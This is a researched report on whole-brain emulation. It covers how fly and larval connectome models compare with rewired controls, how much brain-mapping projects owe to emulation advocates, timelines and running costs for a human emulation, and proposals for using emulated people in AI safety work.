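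The researchers compared each real network with 30 rewired ones, in six families of five. The loosest family kept only the total number of connections. Stricter families also kept the number of connections between broad kinds of neuron, and some of these kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs too. The strictest kept the number of connections between leg segments, between groups of neurons with a common developmental origin, or between groups defined by both.

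Nine of the 30 rewired MaleCNS networks and 14 of the 30 rewired MANC networks produced a rhythm at least as regular as that of the real network. None matched the real networks' coordination.

| | MaleCNS | MANC |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonist score, real wiring | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Highest score of any rewired network | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Rewired networks at least as rhythmic as the real one | 9 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
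| Level reached under the team's criteria | strong | moderate |

More than half of the MaleCNS pairs were inactive and counted as zero, which lowered the score to 0.31. In the two real networks, 16 of the 17 active pairs alternated, compared with about half in the rewired networks. The real networks' advantage was most reliable at the joint between the leg and the body.

To count as "strong", a result had to beat every rewired network and exceed each family's median score by at least 0.15. MANC fell short, with a smallest margin of 0.134. The team recorded these rules before seeing most of the results, but after testing the real MaleCNS network and eight of its rewired versions. They plan to release the dated documents on publication, so outsiders can't yet check them.

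### Moving inputs between opposing muscles

The wiring also suggests why the real networks coordinate better. More than a century ago, the physiologist Charles Sherrington proposed that pathways that excite one muscle inhibit its opponent, an arrangement called reciprocal innervation. Guan and colleagues calculated how strongly each neuron influences the two opposing pools in a pair, directly or through one intermediate neuron. Across all neurons, the typical correlation between the two influences was −0.48 in MaleCNS and −0.38 in MANC, but it was positive in every rewired network. In the real wiring, a neuron that excites one pool therefore tends to inhibit the opposing pool through an intermediate neuron.

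To test whether this arrangement matters, the team swapped inputs between the extending and flexing pools of the same joint. As a control, they swapped inputs only within each pool. Swapping between pools reduced the score from 0.31 to −0.07 in MaleCNS and from 0.17 to −0.06 in MANC, so opposing pools tended to act together. Swapping within pools preserved 81 to 96 per cent of the original score.

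These exchanges had also changed how much excitation and inhibition each motor neuron received, typically by about 30 per cent. The team therefore tried exchanging only connections with the same sign and similar synapse counts. The score fell to a little over half its original value, which did not meet the team's criterion. This version had moved only half as much input between the pools. The team then designed a final version that moved as much input as the first experiment but typically changed each motor neuron's excitation and inhibition by only 2 to 4 per cent.

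In MaleCNS, this last version reduced the score to −0.08 and met all six conditions set in advance, while the controls kept 89 per cent of the original score. In MANC, the score fell to −0.10, but the experiment missed two requirements. The number of motor neurons that kept oscillating was 69 to 77 per cent of the number in the real network, below the required 80 per cent. The controls kept 78 per cent of the original score in the main time window, also below the required 80. The MANC result therefore supports the explanation but did not pass the test, and the loss of coordination may partly reflect the loss of activity.

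MANC's coordination was also less stable. After five simulated minutes, 45 per cent of its runs were still coordinated, compared with all MaleCNS runs. By then, MANC's average score of 0.088 was only slightly above the 0.076 of its best rewired competitor.

The main result depends on treating glutamate as inhibitory. In earlier, shorter simulations, making it excitatory removed the real network's advantage over the strictest rewired families. In a different test, the model correctly predicted whether activating a group of related neurons extends or bends a fly's leg in only 7 of 12 cases, while a simple rule based on the group's neurotransmitter got 9 right. Nobody has yet compared the predicted alternation with recordings from walking flies.

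### How input spreads through a larva's brain

A fly larva's brain is small enough to compare with far more rewired versions. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (Therianos, 2026) modelled 2,825 neurons that all followed the same rule, without any training. It compared this network with 1,000 rewired versions that kept each neuron's number of inputs, number of outputs and total output strength.

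Rewiring hardly changed the network's general behaviour. Three measures stayed 96 to 98 per cent the same: how strongly the network amplifies signals, how many independent patterns of activity it can carry, and how close its output is to being proportional to its input. Part of this similarity was inevitable, because the rewiring preserves a quantity that helps determine amplification.

The path the input took depended much more on the exact connections. When Therianos sent noise into the real network through a small set of input points, it activated 20 per cent of the neurons. The activity was concentrated in the pathway for smell, and little of it reached the mushroom body. Noise activated an average of 67 per cent of the neurons in the rewired networks and all of them in a completely random one.

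He then swapped connections only within groups, so that the number of connections between each pair of cell classes stayed the same. The input now reached 39 per cent of the neurons. Broad cell classes therefore explain part of the restriction, and finer wiring explains the rest. The real wiring and the class-preserving networks differed most in the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's most numerous neurons. The real wiring activated 6.5 per cent of them, and the class-preserving networks activated about 95 per cent.

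Two of his findings passed a comparison with rewired networks but failed stricter checks. He had thought the exact wiring into the mushroom body helped spread smell signals into more distinct patterns, because the best of three simulations did this better than all 30 rewired networks. But the average of the three was well within the rewired range. The second finding, an apparent effect in another smell centre, the lateral horn, failed because random groups of the same size often looked just as unusual.

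These results come from a simplified model that treats neurons as identical and leaves out spikes and chemical modulation. The model shows where signals could travel through the wiring, but not what fraction of a living larva's brain responds to a smell.

### Reflexes, and a control that can mislead

In November 2026, Mauricio Muñoz Arias extended the comparison to whole nervous systems with bodies in *The cyborg fly*. He ran Shiu and colleagues' spiking neuron model on MaleCNS and on Bates and colleagues' map of a female. He then shuffled the connections across the whole nervous system, within broad classes or within cell types. In a further control, he kept every connection but shuffled the synapse counts.

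Feeding depended mainly on cell types. Sugar on the mouthparts made both simulated flies extend the proboscis. The main feeding motor neuron stopped firing when connections were moved between cell types, but fired about as fast as before or faster when they were moved only within a type. Shuffling the synapse counts almost silenced it. A model of this response therefore needs the right cell types and connection strengths, but not the exact partners within each type.

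A reflex that resists a push on the leg needed more exact wiring. In one test on MaleCNS, the joint moved 29 to 51 per cent as far with the reflex working as it did with the muscles switched off, depending on the simulated muscle or motor. In networks shuffled within cell types or by synapse count, it moved 60 to 101 per cent as far. The female's reflex was weaker, and with one kind of simulated muscle it was no different from the shuffled versions.

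Muñoz Arias's evidence on rhythm seems to conflict with that of Guan and colleagues. The spiking models of the leg circuits almost never oscillated. A smoother model of firing rates did oscillate, but usually less after shuffling within cell types, and hardly at all after shuffling the synapse counts. One likely reason is that Muñoz Arias ran each real network and its shuffled versions with the same command strength, while Guan and colleagues searched for the best settings for each network. A rewired circuit may be able to produce a rhythm but need a different command to start it.

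Neither connectome produced standing, six-legged walking or stable flight. Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers, through which the connectome could make the body move faster or turn.

He also showed how such additions can make the wiring seem responsible for behaviour it doesn't produce. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, a preprint mentioned earlier, reported that a simulated fly could find food by smell with real wiring but not with rewired connections. In that simulation, a hand-written rule slows the legs on the side with more odour, and the network supplies one number that sets the rule's strength. Muñoz Arias rebuilt the simulation and counted how many of 32 food sources the fly reached.

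| Version in *The cyborg fly* | Real wiring | Rewired |
|---|---|---|
| Network sets the number | 22.8 | 6.2 |
| Number fixed by hand | 23.5 | 22.9 |

With the rule switched off, the real network reached only 1.9 sources, no better than a random walk. The navigation therefore came from the rule, and rewiring made the fly fail mainly because it reduced the value the rule depended on. The rebuilt version scored below the original's 30.25 and missed the standard Muñoz Arias had set for a faithful copy, so this explanation may not account for all of the published result. But the experiment shows that a rewired control tests only the part of the network's activity that the interface uses.

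### What the wiring has been shown to fix

The best evidence that a model has captured a brain concerns local circuits: which muscles work against each other, where an input travels and which motor neurons respond to a touch or taste. Shiu and colleagues' peer-reviewed model supports this, since shuffling its connection weights almost always abolished the response to sugar. A network's general level of activity and its ability to oscillate are much weaker evidence, because rewired networks often have them too.

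No experiment has yet shown that a connectome alone produces a complete behaviour, such as walking across a room or finding food. The models' failures don't show that the wiring is insufficient in a living fly, because the models lack much of what a wiring map doesn't record.

These controls also can't show whether a model captures one particular fly, because they compare the fly's connections with scrambled ones and not with another healthy fly's. The two real networks in Guan and colleagues' study had different antagonist scores, 0.31 and 0.17, but that could reflect differences between the animals or between the reconstructions.

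## How much of this work was done for the sake of emulation

Researchers made these maps and models for very different reasons. To judge how much a project owes to emulation, we can look at the aims the researchers stated in their papers and grant applications, and at what the funders hoped to get. We can also look at whether the project needed people from the emulation community, meaning those who openly want to emulate brains, or techniques they developed.

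These tests can give conflicting results, for example when a neuroscience charity funds someone who personally hopes to upload a mind. Stated aims are also weak evidence of private motives, because applicants to a health agency have good reason not to mention uploading.

| Project | Stated aim | Funder's aim | Emulation people or tools | Debt to emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire | understanding the fly brain | neuroscience and health | none it clearly depended on | very small |
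| MICrONS | finding out how cortex computes | better machine learning | none it clearly depended on | very small |
| Janelia's fly maps | fly neuroscience | basic biomedical research | a cutting method from an advocate of uploading | moderate |
| Allen Institute's mouse work | mapping brain circuits | machine learning and neuroscience | none it clearly depended on | very small |
| Wellcome's mouse plan | neuroscience and disease | the same | none it clearly depended on | very small |
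| E11 Bio | cheaper maps of mammal brains | mixed | some shared aims and contacts | partial |
| Eon Systems | emulation | emulation, and a return on investment | yes | direct |
| Carboncopies and the memory prizes | emulation | emulation | yes | direct |
| 2025 report on emulation | reviewing progress towards emulation | emulation | yes | direct |

### Maps made for neuroscience and machine learning

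FlyWire's main paper presents the map as a way to study how information flows through a whole brain. Dorkenwald and colleagues hope their methods will "set the stage for future large-scale connectome projects in other species", but they don't give emulation as a reason for the work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for part of it.

The aims are similar at the Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge, where some of FlyWire's leading researchers work. In UKRI's funding record for a later project, *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, the applicants ask what the physical basis of memory is and how disease changes the brain. They also ask, "Could we make better AI by learning from brains?" They wanted money for the UK's first multi-beam electron microscope and planned to study how flies remember before moving on to other insects, vertebrates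 and parts of the mouse brain.

Sebastian Seung, who led one of the two Princeton laboratories behind FlyWire, was on the advisory board of the Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes brain preservation and mind uploading. But according to the Huffington Post (2012), he and another board member, the neuroscientist Olaf Sporns, were sceptical of the foundation's ideas. Seung's place on the board shows that brain-mapping researchers and emulation enthusiasts talked to each other, but it is poor evidence that FlyWire needed the enthusiasts.

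IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, funded MICrONS to improve machine learning, not to emulate a brain. IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* states that the program aims to "revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". The agency hoped for systems that could learn from a single example or sort unlabelled data. Its later summary, *MICrONS* (2022), describes the practical goal as closing the gap between human analysts and automatic pattern recognition.

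The programme's budget was $100 million, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*, and IARPA divided the work among three teams. Seung led Princeton's part of the team that also included Baylor and the Allen Institute. Jacob Vogelstein, who managed the programme, said that turning a theory of the brain into working code involves millions of choices, and he wanted to take them from the brain instead of guessing. David Mumford, a mathematician outside the programme, welcomed the data but called applying the findings to artificial networks "a little more far out".

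This plan is almost the opposite of the one in the 2008 roadmap, in which Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. IARPA wanted to understand the brain well enough to extract its methods without copying the rest.

An $18.7 million contract funded the Allen Institute's part of MICrONS. R. Clay Reid, who led the institute's work on the project, said in its announcement that he wanted to know how a network's connections let it process images or store memories. The institute now also leads one of the centres in the NIH's BRAIN CONNECTS programme. BioTechniques' *Mapping the brain* quotes John Ngai, who directs the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, as saying that scientists need such maps for "unravelling the mysteries of this incredible organ".

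One Allen project, Axonal Connectomics, sounds closer to emulation because the Allen Institute says the group's "ultimate goal" is the complete human brain. But the group presents the work as an extension of connectomics to larger brains, and a map of axons without synapses would not meet even the minimal standard for emulation.

In its planning report, Wellcome makes its case to neuroscientists and medical funders. It expects a whole mouse connectome to have a major impact on "basic and translational neuroscience" and recommends aiming for one in 10 to 15 years. It also recommends mapping many smaller pieces of mouse brain along with their activity or molecules. An emulation project would need such data, but so would anyone trying to interpret the connectome.

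### Kenneth Hayworth's cutting machines

The strongest evidence that brain mapping owes something to the goal of emulation is the work of Kenneth Hayworth, president and co-founder of the Brain Preservation Foundation. He told Business Standard, "My personal long-term goal is to upload a human mind into a machine." A grant from the McKnight Endowment Fund, a neuroscience charity, helped take him to Harvard, according to a press profile reposted in Fight Aging!'s *A Profile of Kenneth Hayworth, Brain Preservation Prize Founder* (2012). There he and Jeff Lichtman developed a machine that cuts brain tissue into thin slices and collects them on tape for electron microscopy.

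The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Kenneth Hayworth* describes Hayworth as a co-inventor of this process who designed and built several of the machines. He then moved to Janelia, which the Howard Hughes Medical Institute runs, to find ways of imaging larger volumes with ion-beam microscopes. These microscopes shave a thin layer off a block of tissue, photograph the fresh surface and repeat. If the block is too large, the shaving damages the images.

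In a 2015 paper, Hayworth and colleagues described a way to cut brain tissue into slabs about 20 micrometres thick with a hot, oil-lubricated diamond knife. The cut surfaces are so smooth that software can later rejoin the neurons across them. Several microscopes can image different slabs at the same time. The Brain Preservation Foundation includes the paper in its reading list on the technology of mind uploading.

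Janelia's fly maps relied on this method. *En bloc preparation of Drosophila brains enables high-throughput FIB-SEM connectomics* gives an earlier imaging speed of about 6,000 cubic micrometres a day. At that rate, a single microscope would have needed about seven years for the hemibrain's 16 million cubic micrometres, even if it could have handled the whole block. The hemibrain team cut the sample into about 13 slabs instead. Berg and colleagues cut the male fly's brain and nerve cord into 66 slabs and shared them among seven microscopes. (Faster scanning also helped, so the slabs don't account for all of the time saved.)

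Interest in emulation therefore contributed something to Janelia's maps, although the institute's aims were ordinary neuroscience. It is harder to say how much Hayworth's beliefs mattered. The Janelia researchers say they borrowed the hot-knife idea from earlier work in light microscopy, so another engineer might have adapted it. FlyWire and the brain-and-cord map by Bates and colleagues used thin slices and didn't need thick slabs.

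Hayworth didn't expect a quick reward either. Scientific American's *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* quotes him as saying that a future of uploaded people is "probably centuries away". Hopes for emulation can evidently motivate someone to improve microscopes even if he expects emulation to arrive long after his death.

### The people who work directly on emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goals of whole-brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if one includes overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software. They warn that the numbers are hard to determine. Much depends on who is included, since the Carboncopies Foundation alone has nearly 100 team members, among them writers, educators and philosophers.

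The Carboncopies Foundation, which works on emulation from data collection to ethics, wrote in *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) that "there is currently no validated working model of any brain", even a very small one. Through its main project, the Brain Emulation Challenge, it is trying to find out which methods can build one. The foundation's software grows an artificial network of realistic neurons and trains it to perform a hidden function. The software then produces the kinds of data a laboratory would collect from living or dead tissue, including simulated microscope images with realistic noise. Contestants receive only these data and try to rebuild the network.

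Because the organisers know the hidden function, they can check whether a contestant's model performs it and where the model goes wrong. Researchers have no such known answer to check against for any biological brain. But an artificial network contains only the biology its designers thought to include, so a method that succeeds on it could still fail on a real brain if they left out something important. The challenge had not yet launched in December 2025.

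Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation also run a prize competition called Aspirational Neuroscience, which offers $100,000 to the first team that reads a non-trivial memory, or another learned function, from a static wiring map alone. Nobody has won it, and the organisers are still working out what should count as "non-trivial". In November 2025 they awarded $25,000 for each of four papers that made progress towards the goal.

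These smaller awards go to existing papers, so they can't have caused the winning research, but they may influence what researchers try next. The 2025 event drew more people than its 115-person room could hold, and scientists from Google, the Allen Institute and E11 Bio joined the panel. The MICrONS paper was nominated.

Eon Systems' *Join our Cause* describes the company's mission as creating "reliable and scalable whole brain emulation". The company raised $3.5 million in a seed round led by Protocol Labs, according to Untapped Ventures, one of the investors. Untapped's announcement wrongly claims that a mouse brain with about 75 million neurons has been completely mapped, perhaps a thousandfold misreading of the roughly 75,000 neurons that MICrONS recorded. Untapped's reasons for investing include treating brain diseases and giving AI developers "biological blueprints for intelligence",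 as well as emulation itself.

E11 Bio is harder to classify because simulation is only one of its goals. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* lists simulation, to "power brain-inspired AI and advance AI safety", alongside cheaper maps, molecular data and new therapies. Its supporters include Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the Hearst Foundations, James Fickel and the Riley & Susan Bechtel Foundation. The $150 million proposal that E11 Bio's head co-wrote for IFP puts AI alignment first. It calls for maps of the circuits that make mammals cooperative, to guide the design of AI systems. This doesn't require a running copy of any brain, so concern about AI safety motivates E11 Bio more than emulation does.

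The 2025 report began in November 2024, when Schons and Isaak Freeman tried to write an article on emulation and found that they couldn't support half of their claims. The report lists the Fieldcrest Foundation and the Foresight Institute as its funders. On the project's website, Zanichelli and colleagues list Fieldcrest Ventures, Foresight and Schons's own company. Another 41 experts contributed. The report discloses that one author, Philip Shiu, holds equity in Eon.

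Mainstream funders have clearly paid for most of the expensive mapping. IARPA's budget for MICrONS was nearly 30 times Eon's seed round, and the 2025 memory awards totaled $100,000. A full comparison would also need E11 Bio's budget and any later investment in Eon.

### Who borrowed from whom

Emulation projects have borrowed from academic neuroscience more than the reverse. Eon Systems built its fly from published academic components, and Shiu worked on FlyWire and the fly brain model in academia before joining the company's team. Konrad Kording and George Church, both of whom Eon Systems lists as advisers, had established academic careers long before the company existed. Church had helped lead one of the MICrONS teams, which planned to label neurons with DNA barcodes. E11 Bio's lead scientist for neuroanatomy, Johan Winnubst, previously ran a Janelia project that traced more than 1,000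 mouse neurons, according to E11 Bio's *Johan Winnubst*.

Emulation groups have also been an audience for academic work. Before the fly connectome was finished, Macrina described the software behind it to the Foresight Institute in a talk titled *AI for Whole Brain Circuit Mapping*. The software already worked by then, so the talk is evidence that emulation groups were interested in the work, but not that they influenced it.

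Apart from Hayworth's machines, ideas about modelling are the most likely case of emulation work influencing neuroscience. In February 2025, Kording told a Carboncopies workshop that researchers may need molecular measurements to infer how a brain works. A year later, he and his colleagues, including Shiu, published their proposal to predict neurons' behaviour from molecular images. The workshop may have helped develop the idea, or he may have presented work he was already doing.

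The two communities' aims are also becoming harder to separate. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026), both leading makers of wiring maps, expect AI to make sophisticated simulations possible and to change what it means to "understand" a brain. If mainstream neuroscientists now want predictive simulations for their own reasons, a project's stated interest in simulation no longer shows that the goal of emulation influenced it.

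### Would the maps have come anyway?

The hope of emulation could have mattered most in the early years. Dorkenwald and colleagues write that scepticism about wiring maps flourished until "a small community of researchers" began to change the situation in the 2000s. In a field that small, one engineer willing to spend years on tissue-cutting machines could make a real difference. Sporns and other neuroscientists on the Brain Preservation Foundation's board told the Huffington Post that Hayworth's obsession had already inspired advances in brain imaging.

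The demand for brain maps is older than the modern emulation programme. The worm's connectome was published 22 years before Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. In 2008, the year the roadmap appeared, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, a British charity, began supporting a consortium of three US laboratories that wanted wiring diagrams of whole brain regions. The foundation's *Connectomics Consortium* explains that many neuroscientists considered such maps critical to further research. The NIH, IARPA and Wellcome later supported mapping for their own reasons.

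On this evidence, FlyWire and MICrONS would very probably exist even if no one had hoped to emulate brains. Without that hope, Janelia's maps might have come somewhat later or used a different cutting method. Eon's fly is the clearest product of that hope and one of the weaker pieces of science.

Laboratory records from Harvard and Janelia would help settle Hayworth's importance, since they could show whether anyone else was developing similar cutting methods, how far they had got, and how long the maps would have been delayed without his. Researchers could also anonymously survey the people who build connectomics tools about why they entered the field and whether they would have stayed without an interest in emulation. The first whole mouse connectome will provide another test. If its makers rely on E11 Bio's barcodes because other methods remain too expensive, people with AI-safety motives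 will have made an important difference. If an NIH-funded team produces it first with electron microscopes and automatic proofreading, the case that neuroscience would have produced the maps anyway will be much stronger.

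## Whether human emulation could arrive before advanced AI, and what it would add

A finished emulation can help make advanced AI safe only if it arrives before that AI or soon after. Schons thinks a well-tested emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly, could exist in three to eight years. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, and either could easily cost ten times as much.

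He also estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion, by multiplying the price of a mouse map by 1,000. That figure assumes today's equipment prices, so his lower figure for a whole emulation presumably assumes cheaper equipment. He doesn't expect AI to bring the dates forward much, because the work has dozens of steps that must be done in order, and chemistry limits how fast researchers can do the many steps that involve handling tissue. Researchers would also have to combine data from many brains to make the first emulations, so these would not be copies of a particular person.

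Other estimates for human emulation fall on both sides of his. In the online discussion *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), David Dalrymple (davidad), a computer scientist who once worked on emulating the worm, described a plan that he thought might succeed before 2040 with unlimited funding. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Anders Sandberg's median date as 2064.

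Some forecasters expect advanced AI much sooner. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) credits one model with tasks of at least 16 hours, which it completes about half the time. If that length grew at the AI Futures rate, it would reach a year of a person's work in the second half of 2028. That is a long extrapolation, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

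The slower forecasts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) in 2047. On these forecasts, human emulation could arrive at about the same time as AGI, but only if Schons's optimistic date is also right.

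### From advanced AI to the first human emulation

Emulation might still matter if it arrived after advanced AI, provided AI made the remaining work fast enough. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (djbinder, 2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, examines this possibility in detail. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and sees "essentially no overlap" between forecasts of emulation and of AGI. That claim is too strong given the survey's median dates.

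djbinder discloses having used the AI model Claude extensively for the estimates and the writing. Claude also wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations and which the author describes as less polished than the main text. Most of the arithmetic is correct, but many of the numbers that go into it are guesses.

Emulating a human brain would first require scanning it. The brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and at roughly 100 bits each, a finished map would fill about 2 petabytes. The raw images would fill some 500,000 times as much. djbinder estimates that scanning it with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. This estimate scales up from a projection that 20 microscopes could image a mouse brain in four years, which nobody has yet done.

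Expansion microscopy might be much cheaper. No light microscope yet combines ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's resolution. If one did, imaging a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years, and the equipment would cost roughly $4 billion. In 2023, davidad estimated that it would take 600,000 microscopes running for ten years, at $120 billion. His estimate is higher almost entirely because he assumed microscopes about 300 times slower.

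To finish in one year, a project would need 16,000 of these microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 people, or equivalent robots, to process 1.2 million blocks of tissue. More equipment would shorten the imaging, but the chemical preparation would still take several weeks.

The second task is to learn the rules by which neurons respond and change. Scientists understand what happens over milliseconds to seconds fairly well, but they know much less about how synapses strengthen or weaken over hours and days. Without the rules for those slower changes, an emulation could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form lasting memories. These rules are hard to learn because imaging a synapse at full resolution destroys the tissue, so researchers can't watch it change in that much detail.

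Small errors in these rules could matter a lot. djbinder points out that sedatives can impair memory and that changing one amino acid in an enzyme can affect how a person thinks. Yet people who lose a large piece of brain can often still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore resemble the original person on a long course of drugs.

To learn the rules, a laboratory could grow many neurons, stimulate them for different lengths of time, then preserve them and examine their molecules. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough. Each batch of neurons also takes one to three months to mature, whatever the budget.

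djbinder assumes that AGI would do the design work and proofreading almost instantly, which leaves the physical steps:

- learning the rules, 3 to 12 months;
- scanning a mouse, emulating it and checking its behaviour, 2 to 4 months;
- scanning a human, 2 to 4 months.

The steps mostly have to happen in sequence, so the total is 7 to 20 months. The author gives six months as the very optimistic case and thinks more than a year is more realistic. A cautious project might also test monkeys first. The estimate assumes that even a superintelligent AI couldn't invent a fundamentally better way to scan a brain, though the author says they haven't thought very hard about alternatives. If that assumption is wrong, the delay could be much shorter.

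### Copying a brain without understanding it

These schedules, like Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, assume that a team can get a working mind by copying a brain's parts. The economist Robin Hanson has defended this idea for decades. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares emulation to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Hanson repeated the comparison, using computer emulators, in an interview with Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*.

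In *The Age of Em*, Hanson adds an argument from evolution. Processing signals is the brain's main job, so evolution should have kept the parts that carry signals fairly isolated from the rest of the cell. He argues that artificial ears and eyes work because the signals there can be separated in this way. He expects scientists to understand how individual brain cells process signals "within a millennium at the most", so his argument gives little reason to expect success soon.

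davidad narrows down what a scan has to capture. People react too quickly for chemicals to diffuse far, so fast thinking must depend on synapses and electrical signals, and voltages exist only across membranes. He doesn't conclude that wiring is enough. The proteins in those membranes determine how a cell responds, and he thinks at least dozens of kinds matter. He gave a 70 per cent chance that measuring them would prove a serious obstacle, and about 30 per cent for glia.

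Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, argues in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) that researchers will have to understand the brain's algorithms before they can emulate a human brain. He attributes the opposite view to Hanson and davidad but warns that he may be misreading them. The description fits Hanson well but davidad less well, because davidad proposed testing the method on lab-grown pieces of human brain tissue and finishing the worm emulation as part of the project.

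Byrnes's most detailed example is oxytocin, the hormone that makes a nursing mother's milk flow. While her young suckle, oxytocin neurons fire together in bursts every few minutes. Researchers could reach these cells easily and knew exactly what they wanted to explain, yet they needed decades to build a model that produced the bursts from the properties of single neurons. The model, published in 2008, relies on chemicals that the neurons release from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. Someone who only wanted to reproduce the function could program a burst every few minutes during suckling.

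Four other examples involve slow or hidden changes inside cells. An animal can learn to avoid a food that made it ill hours later, and neurons that help it learn this keep a molecular trace of a new taste for up to eight hours. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds might be unable to make sense of the data. Neurons can also store information by changing which genes are active. Astrocytes, a type of glia, have daily cycles of gene activity that influence when an animal is active. Many receptors set off chains of reactions that can alter almost anything about a cell, over almost any length of time.

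Byrnes also describes junctions in the thalamus where three neurons meet instead of two, and suspects the brain has many such oddities. If so, describing every component could take as much work as understanding the circuits. His remaining examples are small nervous systems that researchers still can't model successfully. One is the group of about 30 neurons that controls a lobster's stomach, an example he took from a book and hasn't checked. The other is the worm, though he acknowledges that davidad knows that work far better and was more hopeful about emulating humans.

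The eight examples are good evidence that wiring alone is not enough, and that a modeller who doesn't know what a circuit does may not notice what the model lacks. But they don't show that copying without understanding is impossible. The fly results support a position in between. Lappalainen and colleagues built their model of motion vision without programming in how the circuit detects motion, but they could train it only because biologists already knew what the circuit was for.

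Both sides would begin by mapping a human brain and collecting as much other data as possible, but one method would produce a copy that nobody understands, and the other an emulation built from understood parts. The copy would be hard to alter, and Byrnes thinks that would make it safer. With the other kind of emulation, people could experiment with larger brains or different motives.

### What an emulated person would cost to run

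djbinder starts with a detailed neuron model from Zanichelli and colleagues' report and adds lasting changes to the synapses. A simple program would update every synapse 10,000 times a second, whether or not anything was happening there, and would need 400,000 to 1 million H100s, a common type of AI chip. If the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, most of that work disappears. Memory is then the limit, because the chips must hold the state of every synapse.

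The central estimate is 20,000 chips to run one emulated person at normal speed. At $2 per chip per hour, that is $40,000 an hour, as the memo states. The full range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips gives $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The main text presents discarding many of the weakest synapses as a possible further saving, but the central figure already assumes it. Nobody has tested this in a detailed brain simulation. If all the synapses have to stay, storing them would take 3.5 petabytes, which would fill about 44,000 chips and cost nearly $90,000 an hour.

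The same 20,000 chips could run an emulation up to about five times faster than a living person, so an hour of the emulated person's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much as a senior professional at $200 an hour. More chips would allow higher speeds at a higher price. The 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost gap between emulations and human workers, but not the gap between emulations and AI, which uses the same chips.

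Hanson predicted that uploaded workers would multiply and drive down wages, but he assumed that human-level AI would be harder to build than emulation and that a brain would need only 10¹⁵ operations a second. Some researchers still think this much computing might be enough to do the brain's cognitive work. About eight H100s could provide it for roughly $16 an hour.

To get near that cost, developers might train a smaller artificial network to imitate the emulation. djbinder thinks this could work for a person's next few seconds of behaviour but doubts it would capture how their beliefs develop over months or years. The result would also be a simulation rather than an emulation, so it might lose the qualities that made the person worth copying.

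### What emulated people might do for AI safety

The most popular proposal is to copy trusted people and run them fast. AI safety researchers worry that AI is improving faster than safety research, and emulation might let them do decades of work in a few years. People also have long experience of how human minds go wrong. Byrnes's ideal case is a perfect copy of someone very smart and nice, which others could run in large numbers but not modify. He thinks that would be "a pretty great situation", because the copies could take their time building safe AI.

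djbinder objects that such copies would probably arrive after AGI and cost far more than AI or living people. Scanning would also kill the volunteer, and an inaccurate emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane". Even an accurate one might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances, and developers can examine and test an AI system extensively before relying on it. This last point is weaker than the others, since the proposal exists because people doubt that those tests will be good enough.

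Memory may be the biggest problem. davidad said that emulations made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. In the same discussion, Byrnes argued that such an emulation would add little to existing AI. A copy of a great physicist would still know a lot of physics but couldn't spend weeks working out something new and then build on it. davidad left open the possibility that people could divide a large problem into many short tasks that don't require lasting memory. It is uncertain whether AI safety research can be divided this way. Even if it can, and even if emulations could learn, davidad doubted that they would save the world, which is partly why he was not pursuing the idea.

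A second proposal is to make an emulated person more intelligent. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that this would be very helpful if it worked, because the person could improve their own mind and then find a way to prevent a disaster. Proponents hope that a mind that started out human would keep human values as it became more capable. But if small chemical changes can alter a personality, a large increase in intelligence might alter it much more. djbinder also notes that ordinary AI would be easier to improve, so everyone else would have to hold back while this project caught up.

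The least demanding proposal uses an emulation as a reference for human values. Researchers could ask it about a moral choice, restore it to its exact state before the question, and ask again with one detail changed, which they can't do with a living person. This would require far fewer emulations than a research workforce, though one person can't represent everyone's values.

djbinder replies that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and that researchers can interview living people without killing them. Any useful findings about the brain's reward circuits would also come before a finished emulation. The diary example from the 2025 report suggests one thing an emulation could still add, which is how a person would judge a situation unlike anything they had written about. But that would require an accurate copy of a particular person, which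 is harder to make than the generic emulations Schons expects to come first.

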